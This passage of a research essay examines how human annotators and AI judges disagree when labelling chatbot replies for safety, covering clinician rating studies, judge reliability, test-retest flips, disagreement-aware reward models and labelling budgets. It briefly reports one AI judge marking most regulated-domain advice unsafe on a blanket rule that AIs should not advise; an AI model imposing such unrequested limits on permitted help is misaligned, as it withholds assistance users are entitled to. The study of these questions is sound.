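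An earlier study, *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), supports the idea that concrete questions help. It used five yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's reply and reanalysed existing data on how well annotators agreed on the answers. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, averaged 0.73. It was highest (0.82) for whether the reply named a specific resource such as a crisis line, and lowest (0.64) for whether it directly recognised the risk. Judging whether a reply recognises a risk takes more interpretation than checking whether it names a crisis line.

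The material may explain some of the gap too. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians rated 31% of the chatbots' behaviour as best practice, 34% as suboptimal and 24% as having high potential for harm, with the rest not relevant. Such a wide spread makes high reliability easier to achieve. In the psychiatrists' study, Expert C's average scores for the severity and likelihood of harm were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, which leaves little room for replies to differ. As with the Stroop task, reliability is low when the things being measured are much alike. (The paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale but later treats high harm scores as meaning more harm, so it is unclear whether C found the replies unusually dangerous or unusually safe.)

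Alpha also falls when some raters are stricter than others. For the scale on AI limitations, alpha was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. A constant gap between psychiatrists' scores can also make alpha negative. If one psychiatrist gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, even though neither ranked any reply above another.

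The training and the choice of raters could also have contributed, but neither study tested these factors separately. Bentley and colleagues work for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH and employed the six clinicians, so outside raters might agree less. The feedback did not noticeably improve agreement, as alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations and 0.77 after all 90.

Even with the detailed rubric, some disagreements were extreme. Two clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour differently in 229 of 1,350 comparisons (17%). In the most common kind of disagreement, about 63 of the 229, one clinician rated the behaviour as best practice and the other as having high potential for harm. The main alpha figure gives this no more weight than a mismatch between neighbouring categories.

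### Are the most serious cases the most contested?

In Jafari and colleagues' results, the psychiatrists' ratings deviated most on replies that might reinforce hallucinations, by an average of 0.602 points. The average was 0.598 for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for replies that might support self-harm, and 0.461 for replies that might punish behaviour related to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Jafari and colleagues nevertheless report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

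The 0.137-point gap in psychiatrists' disagreement between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant (p = 0.022), but the two categories are near opposite ends of a list of ten, and a gap between extremes is easier to find by chance. The measure also doesn't account for the quality of the replies. If nearly every reply about ADHD was good, the psychiatrists had less to disagree about. Disagreement also didn't rise steadily with the severity of the user's condition. It averaged 0.512 points for mild cases, 0.497 for moderate ones and 0.552 for severe ones.

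Bentley and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared an AI judge, GPT-4o, with the clinicians. The judge's overall alpha with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. Agreement was higher when the clinicians considered the suicide risk imminent than when they considered it lower, and higher when the simulated user spoke openly about it. These subgroups were small, but the result makes sense because someone who describes a plan for tonight leaves less to interpret than someone who says that everybody would be better off without them, although the second person may be in just as much danger.

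The evidence on reward models is mixed too. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten models, which disagreed more on safety pairs than on reasoning pairs but less than on ordinary chat pairs. Ambiguity may therefore predict disagreement better than stakes do. Annotators can agree almost unanimously on a clear emergency yet disagree about vague hints of the same danger.

### AI judges and rare labels

A judge can agree well with people overall and still miss many of the cases that matter most. Bentley and colleagues tested four AI judges against the clinicians' consensus. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall agreement (alpha 0.82) but found only 77.4% of the behaviour that the clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. GPT-5.2 had lower agreement (alpha 0.78) but found 84.9%. The difference is roughly eight of about 100 such ratings, so another set of conversations might reverse the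 order. Still, a developer who chose a judge by its alpha would have picked the one that missed the largest share of the high-harm behaviour.

Raw agreement can be even more misleading. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether each of six AI judges gave the same safety verdict when a request and its reply were shown in the original English and in translations into five other languages. The judges assessed 300 replies to requests for automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 replies to requests involving violence, crime, self-harm and other overt dangers.

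On the first kind of material, a judge based on the model Command A gave matching verdicts 98.67% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09. If 98.67% is an average over pairs of languages, the two numbers imply that the judge gave its less common verdict to about 0.7% of the replies. They also imply that when it gave that verdict in one language, it gave it again in another only about 10% of the time. This is close to the invented example in which the two rounds had no harmful labels in common.

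For overt dangers, the same judge's raw agreement was lower, at 94.62%, but alpha was higher, at 0.37. Someone looking only at raw agreement would conclude that its verdicts were steadier on regulated advice and decisions, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower there. GPT-4o-mini gave every reply involving regulated advice and decisions the same safety verdict in every language, so its agreement was 100% and its alpha was undefined. For the other five judges, alpha was higher on overt dangers than on regulated advice and decisions.

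The judges also disagreed with one another about advice and decisions, and like Experts A and C, they applied different standards to the same replies. In English, alpha for safety was −0.04 for these replies and 0.60 for overt dangers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give advice in regulated fields, while the other judges were more lenient.

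Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so their results do not show which judge was right. They also used machine translation, which can change a reply's meaning, so a changed verdict is not always a mistake. Their test is closer to rewording a judge's prompt than to running the same prompt again.

A small pilot study shows that a judge can fail on a less common label even when people have supplied the expected answers. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, wrote 18 test items about following or ignoring ambiguous instructions, ran them through three small open models and labelled the 54 outputs. One of those models then judged the outputs, with a description of the expected behaviour for each item in its prompt. Its safety-risk labels matched Reynolds's on 72.2% of the outputs, compared with the 79.6% that would have matched if it had always chosen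 the most common label.

The judge did not match Reynolds's label on any of the 11 outputs marked as risky, but it may still have noticed a risk in some of them and rated it differently. Kappa was 0.14, and with no matches on those outputs, kappa could be positive only if the judge had given some of them a label other than the most common one.

Reynolds then tried two other judges. One of them, when its prompt included the expected behaviour, matched 77.8% of Reynolds's labels for whether the model had completed its task. This was the best result of any judge, and always choosing the most common label would have matched 66.7%. But in that run the judge never used the label "partial", which Reynolds had given to 11 of the 54 outputs. A judge can therefore improve its overall agreement while missing every case in one of the categories it is supposed to detect.

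The pilot is much too small to show how often this happens. Its outputs came from only 18 items, one person wrote the items and supplied all the labels, and the judges were small models. The 95% interval for kappa on safety risk, allowing for the number of items, ran from −0.09 to 0.33. The pilot is more useful as an example of how an overall figure can be respectable despite a complete failure on one label.

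### Labelling the same serious cases twice

Most of this evidence concerns disagreement between raters, not how often one rater would change a label. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so Jafari and colleagues could not measure test-retest agreement. Expert C, who had a clear rule about reminding users that they were talking to an AI, would probably have given most of the replies a 2 again. If so, asking C a second time would change far fewer labels than replacing C with A.

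Bentley and colleagues measured repeatability only for AI judges, running each one five times on the 90 conversations. Alpha between runs was 0.98 for GPT-4o, 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.93 for GPT-5.2 and 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Alpha between the four judges was 0.78. If all the judges used the four categories about as often as GPT-4o did, two runs of the same judge disagreed on about 1.5% to 6% of ratings, and two different judges disagreed on about 16%. Rerunning one judge would therefore miss most of the rating changes that switching to another would cause.

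These figures cover all 450 ratings together, so they have the pooling problem described earlier. A 6% flip rate means that about 27 ratings changed between two runs. All of them might have switched between "best practice" and "suboptimal", or many might have involved "high potential for harm", and the overall alpha would not show which.

To test the premise directly, researchers would have the same people label serious and ordinary items twice, under the same instructions and far enough apart to forget their first answers, and then compare the flip rates for serious and ordinary items. Abercrombie and colleagues did something similar with offensive messages, but they chose messages that had already divided annotators. The kidney study can't replace this test because choosing between two described patients is very different from recognising a cry for help in a long conversation.

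The main practical obstacle is finding enough serious items. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, a random sample would need about 200,000 messages to include 100 of them. Even then, if 60 of the 100 kept their label, the 95% margin of error on that 60% would be about 10 percentage points. An automated detector could find likely cases more cheaply, but any messages it missed may well include the indirect hints that human annotators also find hardest to label.

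## Whether a changed label is an error, and what repeated labelling can fix

Finding that a label has changed does not tell a developer what to do about it. If the annotator was careless, the developer can correct the label, and if the instructions were vague, it can rewrite them. But the two labels may come from people with different values, or from someone who had no settled view until the question came up, and then neither label is a mistake. These four explanations predict different results when people label the same items again:

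| Reason for the change | Same person, asked again | Different people | What should reduce the changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inattention | Changes labels even on easy items | Careful annotators agree | Better annotators, majority votes |
| Ambiguity | Changes labels on particular items | Disagree on the same items | Clearer instructions, more context |
| Different values | Rarely changes labels | Stay split, however many labels there are | Keeping the same annotators, though the split remains |
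| Preference formed while answering | Changes labels when the wording or format changes | Tend to shift in the same direction | Always asking in the same way |

### Carelessness and ambiguity

The best evidence for inattention comes from projects that improved their data by reweighting or replacing particular annotators. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes two. In one, researchers gave more weight to annotators who agreed with themselves and with others, and a classifier's score rose from 0.691 to 0.740. In the other, replacing one low-scoring annotator raised alpha from 0.396 to 0.465. The second result is weaker evidence, because removing the annotator who disagrees most with the others will usually raise agreement, even if that person was careful and held a different view.

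Inattention can't explain all of the inconsistency, though. In the four language tasks, all the annotators were inconsistent to a similar degree, and participants in the kidney study took longer over their unusual answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that inconsistent scores in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, persisted among annotators who had passed attention checks, and that neither demographics nor behaviour predicted the inconsistency well.

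A second round can also ask annotators about their reasons. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators decided whether one sentence implied another, explained each label, and later judged whether their explanations were still valid. A label counts as an error only if the annotators who gave it reject all their own explanations for it, so the dataset can separate mistakes from considered disagreement. However, many of Wu's crowdworkers defended replies they had actually rejected, so people may be too willing to accept reasons they believe are their own.

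Some prompts clearly allow two readings. In one example from Zhang and colleagues' *Diverging Preferences*, a user tells a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply describes the server in the first person, and the other plays along by showing a command prompt. Annotators could reasonably prefer either until someone clarifies what the user wanted.

Clearer instructions do not always resolve the underlying dispute. The people who write them may instead make the value judgment for the annotators, as with the VERA-MH rubric.

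Ambiguous instructions can also produce labels that never change. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If each annotator repeated their labels perfectly, their disagreement would look like a difference in values on a test-retest check, even though they were answering different questions.

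### Settled values and preferences formed on the spot

The kidney study is good evidence that people can have stable, conflicting values, but in the language tasks, most of the disagreement could come from people's own inconsistency. Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement about chatbot replies to individual preferences, but their labels come from a single round, so we can't tell whether people would repeat their choices.

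The fourth explanation is that people may not have a preference until they have to express one. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino in which gamblers considered two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average.

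The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. Choosing seems to draw attention to the chance of winning, while setting a price seems to draw attention to the amount of money.

In *The Construction of Preference*, a later book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic present such reversals as evidence that people build preferences from whatever cues are available. Two economists trying to make the reversals disappear listed 13 possible flaws in the experiments and designed new ones to address those flaws, but the reversals remained.

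Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This is the main objection to the theory, since it suggests that people can settle on consistent preferences with enough practice and incentive. Annotators seldom get that kind of feedback. But the bets in the casino experiment were also equal in average value, so it shows that how a question is asked can decide a close choice, not that people lack preferences between clearly better and worse options.

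The equivalent test for AI replies is to have annotators rate each reply separately and also compare them directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) converts the ratings into rankings and checks whether the rankings match the direct comparisons. In the HelpSteer2 study, annotators often preferred one of two equally rated replies, but the five-point scale could just be too coarse to record small differences.

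Rewording the prompt is a more direct test. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but a 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Of 281 pairs of scores for prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave an identical prompt and reply scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 cases to the annotator having no real preference and 14 to a preference constructed on the spot. One person scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100. However, the researchers used the content to decide the cause, assuming that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. Their finding that inconsistency on trivial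 content always reflects missing preferences therefore largely follows from how they classified the cases.

Their result on harm is more important for safety. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators scored prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful than the other half. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistent scores are meaningless, keeping them makes dangerous requests look safer than people consider them. But someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering may also remove people who are simply more lenient. The researchers have not tested whether filtering improves a reward model.

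### The reliability-stability matrix

Abercrombie and colleagues propose combining two kinds of agreement to find out why labels vary:

| | People disagree with one another | People agree with one another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People repeat their own labels | Subjective item with several valid perspectives | Straightforward item with good labels |
| People change their own labels | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor labelling | Systematic errors, or a change in values that everyone shares |

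The last combination should be rare, because people who answer inconsistently can't reliably agree with one another. In the model of Ann and Ben, two people disagree with each other at least as often as they disagree with themselves on average. The combination can still occur if everyone's views change between rounds, as they might after a movement such as #MeToo.

The experiment did not confirm that the matrix works. The researchers expected people to repeat their own labels more often on subjective items than on ambiguous ones, but the two postdoctoral researchers' categories did not predict either kind of agreement (p = 0.26).

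When the researchers instead sorted the items by their agreement figures, 40% were classified as straightforward, 36.5% as ambiguous, 14.5% as subjective and 9% as errors. Earlier annotators had disagreed on every item, so the large straightforward group is surprising. With only 16 annotators per item, chance alone could have put many items in the wrong group.

The failed test is not strong evidence against the matrix either, since the categories were unreliable. But the matrix groups ambiguity with careless labelling, and more data would not fix that. To separate them, a developer would have to check whether the changes are concentrated in particular items or particular annotators.

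### Training on the disagreement

Zhang and colleagues took a different approach and read a sample of the divided pairs, which make up about 39% of MultiPref, to find out what annotators disagreed about. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs, annotators strongly preferred opposite replies. A divided pair could have several causes:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
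| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| The model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One reply complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and getting the preferred length wrong seldom harms anyone. But disagreements about safety and how to refuse were also common in MultiPref. In one safety example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply rejects physical discipline, and the other lists methods.

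An ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score, so it can't distinguish a pair that nobody feels strongly about from one that annotators strongly disagree about. Zhang and colleagues trained a model that gives each reply an average score and a variance. It uses these to predict how the difference between two replies' scores will vary between annotators. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts the model so that the predicted share of annotators choosing each label better matches the labels they gave.

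Suppose reply A leads reply B by an average of 0.3 in two pairs, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3 in the first pair and 1.5 in the second. The model predicts that 74% of annotators will call the first pair a tie and almost none will have a strong preference. For the second pair, it predicts that 26% will call it a tie, 21% will strongly prefer A and 12% will strongly prefer B.

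To test this, the researchers had models rank pairs by how divisive they were likely to be, and measured how often a strongly divided pair ranked above one that people agreed on. Guessing would get this right half the time. On MultiPref, the new model got it right 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for an ordinary reward model trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 58.2% and 48.2%, and a version that predicted the full spread of ratings reached 64.8%. The main version recorded disagreement while predicting individual preferences about as accurately as the ordinary model, but it still detected divisive pairs poorly.

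Another option is to train several reward models with different preferences. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) aim for a set in which the share of models favouring a reply matches the share of annotators who favour it. They prove that a fairly small set can come close. But many populations could produce the same shares. If 60% of labels favour A, 60% of people might always choose A, or everyone might choose A 60% of the time. Halpern and colleagues assume that each annotator has fixed preferences, so their method would represent either case as two groups, one always choosing A and the other never choosing it. Only repeated labels from the same people could distinguish the two cases.

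Treating agreement as a measure of how strongly people feel raises a similar problem. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) use agreement as one possible signal of preference strength, but warn that such signals are noisy. A split vote may mean that nobody cares much, or that people feel strongly and disagree, as they did on 11% of the pairs in MultiPref.

AI judges can hide these divisions too. A judge given a widely used prompt picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators, almost exactly as often as in pairs where they agreed. Zhang and colleagues also used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. For 21 of them, some replies complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge favoured compliance every time. A model designed to refuse whenever people disagree about a request would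 therefore lose marks for following that policy. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability, but a safety test would need to keep them because it is partly meant to measure when a model refuses.

### When correcting for noise erases a minority

Some training methods try to undo label changes instead of preserving them. *When Human Preferences Flip* adapts direct preference optimisation on the assumption that annotators first express a true preference, after which something external, such as a distraction or tampering, may reverse the label. The method has five steps:

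1. For each pair, calculate p, the policy's current probability that people truly prefer the reply recorded as better.
2. Estimate ε, the probability of a reversal, from the replies' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the policy scores them.
3. Combine the two into the probability of the recorded label: (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).
4. Use minus the logarithm of that probability as the penalty, in place of minus the logarithm of p.
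5. After a warm-up period, alternate between improving the estimates of ε and training the policy.

The third step uses the formula for random reversals, but with a separate ε for each pair. Suppose the policy gives a recorded label a 10% chance of being right. In ordinary training, that label has a weight of 0.90. The weight falls to 0.21 if ε is 20%, and to zero if ε is 50%. If ε is 80%, the weight is −0.07, so the label pushes the policy slightly towards the other reply.

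If the estimates of ε are correct, this training has the same ideal solution as training on clean labels. In a test on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels reversed, a small policy trained this way matched 70.8% of clean labels, compared with 51.9% for ordinary training. But the researchers chose which labels to reverse using a formula based on the same kinds of features that the method uses. They also removed pairs with similar scores, whose labels are most likely to change in practice. The test therefore shows that the method can undo the kind of errors it is designed to detect, but not that it can handle real contested items.

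The assumption about where changes come from matters most when a minority has a legitimate view. In the sleeping-pill example, suppose 70% of annotators prefer the advice to see a doctor and 30% prefer the schedule for cutting down, because they can't easily get an appointment. Rearranging the formula gives the "true" preference that the method would infer:

p = (0.70 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If ε is zero, p is 70%. If the method estimates ε at 25%, p rises to 90%, and the advice's lead in score grows from 0.85 to 2.20. If the estimate is 30%, p reaches 100%, so the method treats every vote for the schedule as an error.

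That would be the right conclusion if the 30% had misread the replies. We can't tell from the shares alone whether they did, and the method estimates ε from features of the replies, not from who labelled them. If the same annotators chose the schedule again two weeks later, a developer would have good reason to set ε much lower. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a related objection to noise models in general. They argue that a label with no information about values should be treated differently from one that holds only under a certain wording.

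### Three ways to spend 3,000 labels

Suppose a developer can pay for 3,000 labels, and its data resembles the concentrated dataset, in which 30% of items are contested. Suppose also that 1% of items are high-stakes. It could label 3,000 items once or 1,000 items three times. Or it could label 2,000 items once and spend the other 1,000 labels on repeats, with ten more for each of the 20 high-stakes items and four more for each of 200 others that look contested. If half of those 200 really are contested, the expected results are:

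| | 3,000 items once | 1,000 items three times | 2,000 items once, then repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard error of the harmful share | 0.9 points | 1.4 points | 1.1 points |
| Contested items with split labels | None | 216 of 300 | 91 of the 100 repeated |
| High-stakes items | 30, with 1 label each | 10, with 3 labels each | 20, with 11 labels each |

Labelling 3,000 items once is best for estimating an average. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that it is usually also best for finding out which of two classifiers is more accurate. For example, suppose two classifiers disagree on a tenth of items, one of them is right on 60% of those, and each label is correct 85% of the time. With single labels on 3,000 items, the developer would pick the worse classifier less than 1% of the time. With the majority of three labels on each of 1,000 items, the developer would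 do so about 4% of the time, because each majority label is more reliable but the classifiers are compared on only a third as many items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) similarly found that rating documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

Other research supports collecting many more labels per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could make comparisons of AI models more reproducible. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) studied the same trade-off. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it found one to five raters per item are often too few. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number rose from 40 to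 100 on one dataset when the analysis tracked each rater's behaviour across items.

The results probably differ because the studies have different goals. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has a correct label. If a model should reflect how divided people are, the developer needs enough labels per item to measure that division. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives the example of two texts with the same majority label, although raters lean more clearly towards "toxic" on one.

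Labelling 1,000 items three times is therefore more useful for learning how common contested items are, but it is a less obvious choice for training data. In this example, taking the majority of three labels raises the share that match the more common verdict only from 86.6% to 89.4%, and leaves a third as many items. The best balance may also depend on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) assumed that a good label cost $1 and a weak one 10 cents. It found that it was best to buy only weak labels with $64 or less, only good ones with more than $1,024, and a mixture at budgets in between.

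Targeted repeats are best for investigating important disputes. A single label doesn't show that an item is contested, so the developer has to choose which items to repeat using something else, such as the topic, a small reward margin or disagreement with an AI judge. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) relabels clear mistakes before ambiguous items, to correct as many labels as possible. A developer who wants to understand disputes should relabel the ambiguous items first.

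*Minority Reports* (2025) treats the number of repeats as a separate decision for each task, and also considers cancelling assignments that seem likely to turn out badly. Cancelling makes sense for a question such as whether an image shows a pedestrian, but on questions of value it could exclude people who tend to disagree with the majority.

As with AI judges, even many repeated labels may not settle a contested item. But they show the developer that the item is contested, and the developer can clarify the instructions or keep the disagreement in the training data. The original annotator should label some items again after a delay, since labels from new people alone can't distinguish an annotator's inconsistency from differences in values between annotators.

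AI judges are a cheaper source of repeated labels, but they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine leading models from seven families judge whether one sentence implied another. Together, their votes provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

### What a dataset report should contain

A dataset report should give the flip rate for each category and the number of items it is based on, because an overall rate can hide changes in rare categories. It should also show how labels are distributed across items. With two annotators in each of two rounds, for example, it could give the number of items with four matching labels, one dissenting label or an even split. Including the individual labels, with anonymous annotator codes, would let other researchers check whether changes are concentrated in particular items or particular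 annotators.

Readers also need to know how much time passed between rounds, because short gaps make labels look steadier. The report should state whether the annotators, instructions and order of replies stayed the same and, for an AI judge, whether the model version, prompt and temperature stayed the same. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend including some reworded items, because repeating identical questions can't show whether labels change with the wording.

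A developer can save money by relabelling only a sample. If the true flip rate is about 17%, relabelling 300 random items would estimate it to within about four percentage points. Splitting those 300 items equally among ten categories would widen the margin to about 13 points for each, so rare or high-stakes categories need extra items.

Finally, the report should show the effect of retraining on the second round of labels. This requires a second label for every training pair, or at least for a large subset. By training with several random seeds per round, the developer can separate the effect of the labels from that of the seed. Suppose two reward models trained on the same round order 7% of test pairs differently, and two trained on different rounds order 10% differently. The extra three points are the effect of the changed labels, by the same subtraction that separated Ann and Ben's real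 differences from their inconsistency. A breakdown by category would show whether the effect is larger on safety than on style.
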